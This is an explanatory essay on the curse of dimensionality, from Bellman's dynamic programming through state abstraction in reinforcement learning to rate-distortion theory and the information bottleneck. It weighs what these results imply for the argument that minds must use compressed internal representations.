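# The curse of dimensionality and the efficiency argument for internal representations

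## What is the curse of dimensionality, and what is it said to show about the mind?

The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the memory, computation or data a task needs as the number of input variables increases. A dimension is one variable in the description of an input, such as the brightness of one pixel or the angle of one joint in an arm. Philosophers and neuroscientists have borrowed the phrase from applied mathematics for an argument about minds. They reason that no animal or machine could store a separate response to every situation it might meet, so each must keep a short internal summary of what matters. Many of them conclude that minds contain internal representations, which are states that stand for things in the world.

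The number of possible situations grows quickly as measurements are added. A greenhouse controller that reads one thermometer with ten settings can meet ten situations. A humidity gauge with ten settings raises the number to 100, and a soil probe with ten raises it to 1,000. Ten such instruments give 10 billion combinations (10^10), and twenty give 10^20. At one combination a second, with no repeats, the controller would need about 317 years to see all 10 billion. Coarser instruments do not help much. A picture of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, has 100 dimensions and 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30.

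### Bellman and dynamic programming

Richard Bellman, an American mathematician who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, coined the phrase "the curse of dimensionality". He studied multi-stage decision processes, such as managing a factory's inventory or scheduling patients at a clinic, in which each decision changes the situation that the next one has to deal with. In the preface to his 1957 book, which MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books* reproduces in part, he called "multi-stage decision processes" a formidable set of terms and said he had coined "dynamic programming" to replace it. Historians of the subject usually trace "the curse of dimensionality" to the same preface, though some authors date it to 1961, the year of his *Adaptive Control Processes*.

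Bellman recognized the difficulty before he had a name for it. The classical way to plan a series of decisions was to list every possible series, work out what each would yield, and pick the best. Ten decisions with ten options each give 10 billion series. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) called this a "price of excessive dimensionality" and blamed it on "a demand for too much information". A planner doesn't need the whole series in advance, only a rule that gives the next decision from the current state of the system, meaning the set of quantities that describe the system at that moment.

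To find such a rule, Bellman relied on what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones must be the best possible for the state it led to. This allows a planner to work backwards. Let f_N(p) be the best result obtainable from state p with N decisions still to make, and let T_k(p) be the state that option k leads to. Then

f_N(p) = max over k of f_(N−1)(T_k(p)).

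The planner finds the best result from every state with one decision left, uses those results to find the best with two left, and so on. For a system with 100 states, ten decisions and ten options, this takes about 10,000 comparisons instead of 10 billion. Albert Newhouse, who reviewed the 1957 book, explained the idea as replacing one many-dimensional decision with a series of one-dimensional ones.

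The method suffers from the curse of dimensionality because the planner must store the value of f for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. If each of N variables can take M values, the table has M^N entries. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) reported that their procedure was extremely efficient with one state variable and feasible with two, but ran into difficulty with three. At 100 values per variable, three variables need a table of a million numbers, which was more than the fast memory of the time could hold. Memory has grown enormously since then, but each extra variable with 100 values multiplies the size of the table by 100, so better hardware makes room for only a few more variables.

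### Three senses of the phrase

Later writers have stretched the phrase over several difficulties, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

In Bellman's own sense, the curse of dimensionality is a computational problem in which there are too many states to evaluate or store. The board game Go is a standard example. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), a set of lecture slides from McGill University, gives the number of Go positions as about 10^170. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so no memory could hold an entry for each position, even though the rules of the game fit on a page.

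In its statistical sense, the curse concerns how much data a learner needs. A learner that does not know the right responses in advance has to get them from examples, and examples cover a space of many dimensions very thinly. A million different greenhouse readings, each paired with the best action, would cover one in 10,000 of the 10 billion combinations, and a learner that treated every combination separately would have no information about the rest. The textbook section *The Curse of Dimensionality* describes the related "empty space phenomenon", in which the same number of data points lie much farther apart when there are more variables. Suppose the data are spread evenly and the learner averages over the nearest tenth of them. That neighbourhood spans a tenth of the range when there is one variable, but about 79 per cent of the range of every variable when there are ten, so it is no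 longer local. The amount of data a learner needs depends on what it may assume about the pattern, and is sometimes far less than these examples suggest.

In its geometric sense, the phrase refers to how distances between points become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points in a square with sides of length 1 are on average 0.52 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are close and others distant. In the 1,000-dimensional equivalent, the average is about 12.9, but the standard deviation is still only 0.24. Every point is then about as far from every other, and the most similar case seen so far is barely more similar than the rest. This result assumes that the variables are independent. In photographs or recorded speech they are strongly correlated, and distances can remain quite informative.

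The argument about minds draws on the computational and statistical senses of the curse, and its basic form does not rely on facts about distances. A creature could face too many situations to store a response to each, and its life is too short to learn the responses one at a time. *The Curse of Dimensionality Problem*, the abstract of a 2009 workshop at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, mentions both difficulties and says that little is known about how the human brain handles them with relative ease.

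### The name of a problem

The curse of dimensionality is a problem, and compressing the input is one proposed remedy. Bellman tried another. Discussions of the mind sometimes treat the curse as if it were the discovery that brains compress what they perceive.

Bellman and Dreyfus proposed writing the function f as a weighted sum of fixed polynomials, storing only the weights instead of the table, and recalculating any value of f when they needed it. They wrote that they wanted to trade computing time, which was expensive, for "additional memory capacity, which does not exist". Their comparison below assumes 100 values per variable and polynomials of degree five or less.

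| State variables | Values in a full table | Weights to store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 million | 56 |
| 4 | 100 million | 126 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 252 |

The 252 weights can stand in for 10 billion values only if f is smooth, so that its value at one point is a good guide to its value nearby. No set of 252 numbers could reproduce 10 billion unrelated ones. The storage figures for several variables were calculated rather than measured in a trial. The paper's worked example has a single variable, for which the polynomial and the full table agreed closely (8.666 against 8.67 at one end of the range).

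This remedy matters to the argument about minds because it shortens the rule without shortening its input. The machine still needs the exact setting of all five variables to calculate a value. So the curse can be eased without summarizing the input, provided the rule that connects input to response is simple enough.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the modern discussion uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the learner is in some state, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. Its policy is the rule that gives an action for each state. (Bellman used "policy" for a sequence of decisions.) The learner tries to find the policy that brings the most reward over the long run. In the greenhouse, the state is the set of instrument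 readings, the actions are to heat, to water or to open a vent, and the reward might be the day's plant growth less the cost of fuel. Watering today may not increase growth until next week, so many learners also estimate the value of each state, the total reward they can expect from that state onwards.

The simplest learner keeps its policy or its values in a lookup table with a separate entry for every possible input, so whatever it learns at 21 degrees it must learn again at 22. This is manageable with ten states but impractical with 10 billion. The usual solution is function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable numbers, often a neural network. Adjusting the numbers after one state then also changes the response to others. This is Bellman and Dreyfus's idea, except that the numbers now come from experience.

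Textbooks usually take the state as given. They explain what the learner should do once it has a description of its situation, but not how a stream of raw sensory input becomes a description of manageable size. The argument about minds is about that earlier step.

### Summaries and representations

A compressed summary is an internal state with fewer distinguishable values than the input it is computed from. The encoder is the process that turns the input into the summary. Suppose the right action for the greenhouse controller depends only on whether the air is too hot and whether the soil is too dry. Its encoder could then reduce 10 billion combinations of readings to four. A table with four entries is easy to store, and a few days of experience would fill it.

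A summary can meet that definition without being *about* anything. An internal representation, in the philosophical sense, is an internal state that stands for something, can be accurate or inaccurate about it, and guides behaviour because of this. The float in a toilet cistern shows why the two notions need separate names. Its height condenses the arrangement of an immense number of water molecules into one quantity, which opens and closes the valve, so it is clearly a compressed summary. Yet a plumber can explain the whole device in terms of buoyancy and a lever, and gains little from adding that the float represents the water level.

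The greenhouse controller is a harder case. If somebody aims a hairdryer at the thermometer, the summary changes to "too hot" while the air in the house stays cool. One observer will call this a mistake, and so treat the state as a representation of the air temperature. Another will answer that the state responded to the thermometer as it always does, and that this is a mistake only to the people who installed the controller. Counting the values the state can take does not show which observer is right. There is also no agreed test. In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) noted that critics had been attacking the explanatory usefulness of representation for some time, and that it remained unclear what an explanation must do to count as genuinely representational.

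### The efficiency argument

With these terms in place, the reasoning from the curse of dimensionality to the nature of minds has four steps.

1. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so no system of realistic size and lifespan can store or learn a separate response to each.
2. Good behaviour depends on only a small part of what the input contains.
3. A short summary that keeps this part is therefore enough for good behaviour.
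4. Capable systems therefore have internal representations.

Step 1 is arithmetic, and hardly anyone contests it. It rules out only the lookup table. Step 2 is a claim about the world and the tasks that creatures face in it. It would be false of a greenhouse in which each of the 10 billion combinations needed a different treatment, because the encoder could discard nothing. Everyday tasks do not seem to be like that. A driver has to notice that the traffic light is red but can ignore the pattern of leaves behind it. How much a system can discard in a given task has to be measured. Step 3 follows from step 2 if some process can pick out the relevant part with a practical amount of memory and computation. An encoder that was itself an enormous lookup table would save nothing.

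Step 4, the disputed one, goes beyond step 3 in two ways. First, even if a summary would be enough, capable systems might not use one. They might instead apply a simple rule to the full input, as Bellman and Dreyfus's machine did. Some neuroscientists close this gap with the stronger claim that any system without internal states of the right kind must fail because there is too much to memorise. Second, even if every brain and every successful machine used compressed summaries, those summaries might not be representations. Anti-representationalists, who hold that cognition is best explained without internal representations, can accept the first three steps and regard the summaries as no more representational than a cistern float. A defender of step 4 also has to show that the summaries stand for something and can be wrong about it, and the saving in memory and experience does not by itself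 show this.

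## How does a compressed summary reduce the cost of learning and acting?

Suppose a forager senses 20 yes-or-no cues at every moment, such as whether a bush is within reach or a bird is calling, and can pick, dig, go left or go right. The cues make 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible states. A lookup table with a value for each of the four actions in each state needs 4,194,304 entries. The result of an action varies from one occasion to the next. If the forager must try each action ten times in each state to get a usable average, it needs about 42 million trials. At one trial a minute for twelve hours a day, that would take about 160 years.

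Suppose only three cues affect what the forager gets or what happens next: whether a bush is within reach, whether its fruit is ripe, and whether it has a lot of fruit or a little. A forager whose summary keeps these three and drops the other 17 has eight states to learn about and can finish learning in under six hours.

| | All 20 cues | The three that matter |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1,048,576 | 8 |
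| Values to store | 4,194,304 | 32 |
| Trials, at ten per value | 41,943,040 | 320 |
| Transition probabilities to store for planning | about 4.4 trillion | 256 |

The last row applies to a forager that plans ahead. For each action, it needs to know the probability of moving from each state to every state, so the number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of states.

Each cue the forager drops halves the table, so dropping 17 cues shrinks it by a factor of 131,072. That factor does not depend on the choice of ten trials. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reviews proven results on how much experience a learner needs. For a table with S states and A actions, the number of runs through the task grows as SAH³/ε², where H is the number of decisions in a run and ε is how far short of the best policy the learner may fall. The required experience grows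 linearly with S, so dividing the number of states by 131,072 divides the required experience by about as much.

That comparison is with a lookup table, but the forager could also use Bellman and Dreyfus's remedy and score each action by a weighted sum of all 20 cues, which takes 21 numbers per action, or 84 in total. This works if each cue adds its own fixed amount to the value of an action. It fails if ripe fruit is worth something only when the bush is within reach. The eight-state forager doesn't need this assumption, because its small table can hold any pattern over the three cues.

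### State abstraction

Reinforcement-learning theorists call a grouping of this kind a state abstraction. It is a function φ, the encoder, that maps the set S of detailed states to a smaller set of abstract states. Two states s₁ and s₂ are in the same group when φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), and the learner treats all states in a group alike.

The definition allows any grouping, including one that puts ripe fruit with unripe. According to *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026), methods differ mainly in what they treat as important enough to preserve. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the earlier proposals into a single hierarchy. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.) In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*,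 the same three researchers summarize the hierarchy's properties, asking whether a planner that works only with the groups still finds the best policy, and whether Q-learning does. Q-learning is a standard method that stores a value for each action in each state. Each time the learner takes an action, the method moves that action's stored value towards the reward received plus the best stored value in the next state.

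| What the grouping preserves | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards and the chances of reaching each group next | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
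| The best action and its value | Finds the best policy | Values may never settle, but the top-ranked action is right |
| The best action only | Can go wrong | Can go wrong |

Each row preserves less than the one above it, and so permits larger groups. The top row is also known as bisimulation, and *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the formal definition. States s and s′ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group C,

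r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and Σ_{u in C} P(u | s, a) = Σ_{u in C} P(u | s′, a).

Two states can be grouped together if each action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same chance of landing in each group. The forager's irrelevant cues meet this condition even if they change over time. A bird may call in bursts and then fly off, but two states that differ only in the bird offer the same rewards and the same chances of moving among the eight groups. The 131,072 states in each group can therefore be treated as one.

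An example from Walsh and colleagues shows how the rows further down differ. An agent moves about a grid, and the state also includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. The agent can change either, but doing so incurs a penalty and never helps it reach the goal. The counter affects nothing else, so every grouping of interest drops it. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour, so a grouping that preserves the value of every action must keep the colour, but one that preserves only the best action and its value can drop it. With d = 100, each position on the grid has 10,000 versions in the full description, 100 in the grouping that keeps colour, and one in the coarser grouping.

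### Enough for acting, too little for learning

Grouping states by best action compresses far more than anything else in the hierarchy. A forager with four actions never needs more than four groups, however many cues matter. Four groups would be enough even if each of the million states had to be treated individually, but then the table would be small only because the encoder contained the entire policy.

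A grouping by best action can also prevent the forager from learning. Suppose it stands at a fork in the trail. The left branch takes one berry's worth of extra effort and ends at a laden bush with ten berries. The right branch ends at a sparse bush with two. Going left is worth nine berries and going right two. At either bush the best action is to pick, so a grouping by best action puts the two bushes together and drops the cue that tells them apart.

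A summary that treats all bushes as the same does no harm to a forager that already has the right policy, which is to go left at the fork and pick at the bush. But a forager that has to find this policy by Q-learning will fail, because it stores a single value, V, for being at a bush. It values going left at V − 1 and going right at V, so it prefers right whatever V is, and more experience won't change the ranking.

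To act well at the bush, the forager only has to know what to do there, but to learn what to do at the fork, it also has to know how good it is to reach the bush. This is a problem only for methods that pass value back from one state to the one before. Walsh and colleagues add that searching directly among policies may still work with the coarsest grouping. For example, a forager that walked each branch many times and compared the total food it collected would soon go left.

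### Grouping states that are only nearly alike

Exact groupings are rarely available outside toy problems, since no two situations yield exactly the same rewards. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, worked out what a learner can lose by merging states that are merely similar. Suppose it merges two states only if, for every action, their values under the best policy differ by at most ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward n steps away counts for γ^n of its face value. Then the policy that is best for the groups falls short of the true best policy, from any starting state, by at most

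2ε / (1 − γ)².

The square comes from errors compounding twice. Averaging within groups distorts the value of each action by up to ε/(1 − γ), and the learner may then choose a slightly worse action at every step.

With γ = 0.95, the highest possible value of any state is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and the bound is 800ε. Merging states whose values differ by up to 0.001 can reduce the value obtained by at most 0.8, or 4 per cent of the maximum. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 8, or 40 per cent. At ε = 0.025 it reaches the maximum of 20 and no longer guarantees anything.

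The guarantee is much weaker if the learner merges states by the similarity of their rewards and transitions, which it can estimate without solving the whole task. The bound then becomes 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of detailed states. For the forager's million states, the bound rules out total failure only if ε is below about 1.3 billionths. Because the bound grows with the number of detailed states, the guarantee is itself subject to the curse of dimensionality. It is a worst-case bound, however, and gives little information about typical cases.

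Abel and colleagues also ran experiments, with γ at 0.95, in which they merged states by value. In a grid of ten rows and four columns where the best action is always to go up, the 40 states merge into ten with no loss of performance, and a wider grid would still need only ten. In a simulated taxi task, performance held until ε reached about 0.025 and then fell sharply. Abel and colleagues think the merging had erased information the taxi needed to complete a trip, so it could no longer earn any reward. In a random problem with 100 states, performance declined gradually because many policies were nearly optimal. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, studies how much loss to accept for a given amount of compression.

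In all these experiments, the researchers solved the full problem before grouping the states. That was a sensible way to see how much compression is possible, but a learner that had already solved the problem would have no further use for the summary.

### What the encoder costs

The forager's 320 trials don't include the resources needed to store and run the encoder that produces the summary. In this example, those needs are small. Five bits are enough to identify one cue out of 20, so 15 bits specify the choice of three, and the forager only has to read three sensors. An encoder that assigned the million states to eight groups in an arbitrary pattern would need a table with three bits for every state, or about 3.1 million bits. Real encoders fall somewhere in between. No animal has a receptor for ripeness, so it must work out ripeness from the responses of many receptors, and repeat that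 processing every time it looks.

Each extra sensor also uses energy or bandwidth, as Drasar (2022) points out in *Perception of the Environment*, a chapter on software agents that defend computer networks. He recommends ranking sensors by their importance to the agent's decisions, running a basic set and switching on the others when needed. A good summary can thus reduce the input an agent collects as well as the memory it uses.

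Finding the right three cues takes more trials. There are 1,140 ways to choose three cues from 20, so a forager that tested each triple separately, with 320 trials apiece, would need 364,800 trials. That is still 115 times fewer than the full table requires. If the forager remembers all 20 cues on each trial, it can use the same record to test every triple. In favourable conditions, the number of trials it needs then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of triples, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,140 is only about 10.

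Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this kind in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*. In their setting, a state has d variables with S values each. At most k of the variables respond to the learner's actions and determine the reward, while the others change by themselves and don't affect the task. Learning with a table takes an amount of experience that grows with S^d, but their algorithm needs an amount polynomial in S^k and log d. For the forager, S^k is 8 and S^d is 1,048,576. Another 20 useless cues would square the size of the table but add only 1 to the base-2 logarithm of d. The theorem doesn't specify the polynomial's exponents, so it doesn't give a number of trials. It also assumes that the learner can reach every relevant state with at least some minimum probability.

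The paper also explains why picking out the variables is harder for an agent that acts than for a statistician with a fixed data set. A cue may matter only in a situation that the forager has to plan its way into, so the forager cannot finish testing cues before it starts exploring. Its own habits can also mislead it. If it tends to go left when a bird calls, and the better bushes are on the left, birdsong will predict food in its records although the two are unconnected.

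The forager also cannot ignore everything outside its control, since rain may determine whether picking is worthwhile. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) studies problems in which only some of the variables respond to the agent. The main part of the reward lost during learning depends only on the size of the uncontrollable portion of the problem, and the paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

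### The computing cost of the search

Finding a summary takes both experience and computation, and a problem that needs little of one can need a great deal of the other. If ten of 1,000 cues matter, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. Identifying the right set takes only 78 bits of information, so a modest amount of experience might be enough, but no machine could check the sets one at a time.

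Theorists study this gap in problems where a small set of hidden states produces very rich observations, such as a few situations that produce endlessly varied camera images. Each observation belongs to exactly one hidden state, and the learner knows a class of possible encoders but not which one is correct. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) reports that the first algorithms for such problems had to enumerate the whole class. Later ones instead call an optimization or learning procedure that they assume to be efficient. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) notes that learning in these problems is typically intractable without such help, because it includes classification problems that are already intractable. It adds that learners provably gain from access to the hidden state during training. A robot can get that access in a simulator, where the engineers know the true position of every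 object.

Neural networks search for an encoder by gradual adjustment instead of enumeration, and experiments on how well this works have given mixed results. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods that train an encoder to place states close together when they have similar rewards and similar futures, using 370 configurations of simulated control tasks with several kinds of irrelevant noise. Two simpler methods were strong competitors. One trains its encoder from reward alone, and the other also trains the summary to predict the next reward and the next summary. Matching distances gave a marginal benefit when its effect was isolated.

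Adding more irrelevant variables hardly made the tasks harder, but a random projection, which blends relevant and irrelevant variables in every input, remained difficult. The forager's problem is the easy kind because each cue arrives separately and the encoder only has to leave some out. If each sensor responded to a mixture of ripeness and birdsong, no set of three sensors would be enough.

Learners that train their summaries to reconstruct the input image use capacity on the background as readily as on the task. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Their method, VIBES, instead trains the summary to predict the reward and the next summary. During training, a second network makes the same prediction from the full history. Where the second network does better, the summary has lost information that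 the task requires, and training corrects the summary.

VIBES had the highest average score on a standard set of control tasks with strong visual distractions. On a set of robotic manipulation tasks, it roughly matched a leading reconstruction-based system with less than a third as many learned parameters. But the theory behind it complicates the efficiency argument, because an encoder that kept the entire history would also meet the training objective perfectly. The pressure to discard information comes from a separate limit the designers set on how much the summary can carry. A system can therefore do its task very well without compressing anything, unless its capacity is limited or something else penalizes extra information.

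### Who pays for the summary

The forager's 320 trials cover all the learning it needs only if it already has the encoder. Evolution may have supplied one. An animal born with eyes tuned to the colour of ripe fruit starts life with something like the eight-state table, because the trial and error happened over generations of ancestors, some of which attended to the wrong things. The inherited encoder is useful for as long as ripe fruit keeps its colour.

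The work of finding a compact summary can also fall to a designer. For a long time, engineers picked the input variables for learning systems by hand. Efroni and colleagues observe that this takes considerable expertise and works badly if the engineer leaves out something relevant. Drasar thought that network defence had as yet no satisfactory alternative to building the agent's picture of its world by hand and testing it laboriously. He was also wary of automatic compression because people may be unable to follow an agent's explanations if its summary does not correspond to anything they recognize.

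The remaining possibility is that the summary comes from earlier learning. The reinforcement learning researchers Jong and Stone wrote that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies", and proposed discovering it in easy tasks and carrying it over to hard ones. Walsh and colleagues give a procedure for this, in which the learner solves several source tasks, finds the variables that matter in each, and keeps for the new task every variable that mattered in any of them.

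A compressed summary is more useful to a forager with many related tasks ahead of it. Suppose the forager fills in the whole table once, in 42 million trials, to find out which cues matter. It saves no trials on that task. Averaged over ten tasks that depend on the same three cues, the total comes to about 4.2 million trials per task, and over a thousand tasks it comes to about 42,000. But a later task may depend on a fourth cue. Walsh and colleagues warn that the chosen variables may be insufficient if the learner has seen few source tasks or if the new task is unusual. In *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) found abstractions that hold across a distribution of tasks with high probability, as well as pathological cases in which an abstraction makes performance worse.

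### When a good summary is free and learning is still expensive

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that learning can be slow even if a learner like the forager is given an excellent summary. A representation in their sense is a set of d features, numbers that describe each state and action, and it is good if a weighted sum of the features gives the right values or picks out the right actions. Their proof doesn't depend on whether the features represent anything in the philosophical sense.

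The proof uses a branching path. Suppose the forager's trail forks 20 times, with food at one of the 1,048,576 ends and nowhere else. A walk that ends without food rules out only that end, so the forager has to try about half of them, or 524,000, before it can expect to succeed. Each additional fork doubles that number.

In one version of the result, the features predict the value of every action, under every policy, with a small error. Such features can be built by giving each place on the trail a random direction in a space of many dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. With about 5,500 dimensions, a million of them can have pairwise overlaps below 0.1. If the weights are set to the direction of the place with the food, the weighted sum is 1 for that place and within 0.1 of zero for all the others. The features are therefore good by the definition,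 and the forager has 5,500 weights to find instead of a million table entries. But because the directions are random, they give no information about where the food is, so the forager can find the right weights only by finding the food.

Another version concerns policies. The best policy is a list of 20 turns, one for each fork, so a forager that only counts the forks it has passed has all the information it needs to act optimally. This policy fits in 20 bits, but the forager must still find the right list among 1,048,576, and a nearly correct list earns nothing. Du and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even when the features separate the best action from the alternative by a clear margin.

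The result holds even if the forager has a complete map of the trail and the outcome of every turn is certain, as long as the location of the food is unknown. The features are also good enough to learn from. If someone supplied a fixed and representative set of situations with their correct values, a modest number of examples would be enough. The difficulty is that the forager must choose where to look, and it has not yet found the informative place.

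The strictest grouping in Li and colleagues' hierarchy would remove the difficulty. It would sort the places at each level of the trail into those on the way to the food and those off it, making 41 groups, and a learner could then solve the problem in fewer than 80 walks. But nobody could build the encoder without knowing where the food was. A summary can make learning fast because it already contains much of the answer, and then the work of learning has only moved to whoever built the encoder.

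Later work found a related obstacle in computation. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, considered features that give exactly the right values for every policy in a given set, but not for all policies. Even when the learner could query a simulator at any state, finding a nearly optimal policy was NP-hard for one natural set of policies, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Efficient methods do exist when the features are exact for every policy.

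These are worst-case theorems, and the forking trail is an extreme case. Du and colleagues argue that it still matters because almost any choice of features makes the trail hard. But the trail has a single reward and no sign of progress on the way to it, while a real forager can often smell fruit before seeing it, or find a few berries near a better patch. Help from another forager makes an even greater difference. Du and colleagues note that a learner that can watch an expert needs only a modest number of examples, and on this trail a single guided walk would reveal all 20 turns.

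## What should a summary keep, and what can it discard?

The forager's summary kept three cues out of 20 because only those three affected what it got or what happened next. Information is relevant to behaviour when a system without it would do worse in at least some situations. In most tasks, though, some cues matter only a little or only rarely, and a system with limited memory cannot keep everything that would help. Rate-distortion theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s and 1950s, gives the smallest number of bits needed to keep error within a given limit.

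### Half a bit for a coin

Suppose a system has to keep a record of the flips of a fair coin. Each flip has two equally likely outcomes, so an exact record takes one bit per flip. The rate of a summary is the number of bits it carries, here per flip. Its distortion is the average cost of the errors that result from relying on it, here the fraction of flips it gets wrong. A system that keeps no record and always guesses heads has a rate of zero and a distortion of one half. Between these extremes, the lowest possible rate at distortion D is

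R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

H(D) is the entropy, or average uncertainty in bits, of an event that happens with probability D.

| Flips recorded wrongly | Bits needed per flip |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 11% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |

In storing a record of fair coin flips, allowing the first few errors saves the most memory. A system that can tolerate getting 11 per cent of the flips wrong needs only half a bit per flip. Storing every other flip and guessing the rest uses the same amount of memory but gets 25 per cent wrong, because half the guesses fail (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation*).

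A better code works on long runs of flips. Suppose the system has a list of reference sequences, each n flips long, and records only which one is closest to the actual run. About 2^(nH(0.11)) runs, or roughly 2^(n/2), differ from a given reference in at most 11 per cent of places. There are 2^n possible runs, so roughly 2^(n/2) well-spread references cover nearly all of them, and recording the closest one takes about n/2 bits.

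Short runs do not allow this saving. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) works through the case of recording two flips with one bit. One bit can choose between only two reference sequences, and each matches just one of the four possible pairs. The other two pairs have at least one flip wrong, so no code can get the average error below 25 per cent of flips. Long runs need a long list of references, about 10^15 entries for 100 flips, so unless the references follow some simple rule, the curse of dimensionality returns inside the encoder.

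For other inputs and other kinds of error, the minimum rate is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all encoders with average distortion of at most D.

X is the input, X̂ is the system's estimate of it, and I(X; X̂) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The formula doesn't determine whether the summary represents the coin, but the philosopher Manolo Martínez argues that efficient codes are representations.

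### Which errors count

The formula for the coin treats every wrong flip as equally bad. A different measure of distortion can change what is worth keeping as well as how much. Suppose the forager meets eight equally common kinds of berry, four edible and four poisonous. If any misidentification counts as an error, it needs three bits to avoid errors. With only one bit, it can sort the berries into two groups and guess one kind from each. It will then be right for two kinds out of eight however it draws the groups, so it has no reason to separate the edible berries from the poisonous ones. If only confusions between edible and poisonous count, one bit is enough to avoid every error, provided it records whether the berry is edible.

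One kind of error can also be more harmful than another, and a summary that avoids the harmful kind may have to carry more information even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose half the berries are poisonous and the forager can tolerate misjudging 11 per cent of all berries. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, it needs at least half a bit per berry, as with the coin. If it must never take a poisonous berry for an edible one, all its mistakes must be edible berries left on the bush, and the minimum rises to 0.58 bits.

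Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, use plants of this sort to explain why systems with limited capacity might sort the world into categories. They calculated the best summary of a continuous quantity when errors that cross a category boundary are penalized heavily and small errors within a category are barely penalized. When capacity is low, the reconstructed value jumps abruptly at the boundary.

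The number of bits a fact takes has little to do with its importance. Gershman Lab's *Principles of perceptual representation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a predator that is present one time in a thousand. Always detecting the predator takes only about 0.01 bits per observation on average, because it is nearly always absent. But an animal that ignored predators would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. A summary that minimized the plain error rate under a tight limit on bits could therefore leave out the predator and keep some trivial fact that varies more.

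### The information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory gives the shortest summary for a given distortion measure, which defines what counts as an error, but it doesn't help choose that measure. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that choosing the measure arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features to keep. For recorded speech, nobody knows exactly which components of the sound a listener uses, so nobody can write down the correct measure.

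They proposed to name a second variable, Y, that the summary should be informative about. For speech, Y might be the words spoken. A transcript carries far less information than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, but loses nothing about the words. The best summary T of an input X is then the one that minimizes

I(T; X) − β I(T; Y).

I(T; X) is the number of bits the summary keeps about the input, and I(T; Y) is the number of bits it provides about the relevant variable. A good summary keeps the first small and the second large. The number β is the most bits of memory worth using to gain one bit of relevant information. At β = 0, only memory counts, so the best summary puts every input in one group. As β grows, the summary becomes more detailed.

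Suppose two things matter to the forager: whether fruit is ripe and whether the bush holds a lot of it. The two are independent, and each has a probability of one half. The fruit's colour shows ripeness without error, while the droop of the branches agrees with the amount of fruit 89 per cent of the time. Storing either cue takes one bit, but colour gives a full bit of information about what matters, and droop gives 1 − H(0.11), or about half a bit. If the forager must either keep a cue whole or drop it, colour is worth keeping when β is above 1 and droop when β is above 2. Birdsong is never worth keeping because it gives no information about ripeness or the amount of fruit.

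Tishby and colleagues also found the general form of the solution. The probability of putting input x into group t is proportional to

p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the group's prediction about Y is from the prediction based on x alone. Two inputs belong in the same group if they have the same implications for Y, however different they look. State abstraction groups states in a similar way, using rewards and transitions in place of Y. D serves as a distortion measure, which Tishby and colleagues derived from the objective rather than assuming it. To find the groups, a program starts from a provisional grouping, computes the prediction about Y for each group, reassigns the inputs accordingly, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

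Somebody still has to choose Y. If the aim is to identify the speaker in the same recording, the voice is what matters, and a transcript is useless. The method also assumes that the full statistical relation between X and Y is known. Tishby and colleagues did not address how to learn it from a limited sample, which is much of the difficulty for the forager.

### The summary that loses nothing

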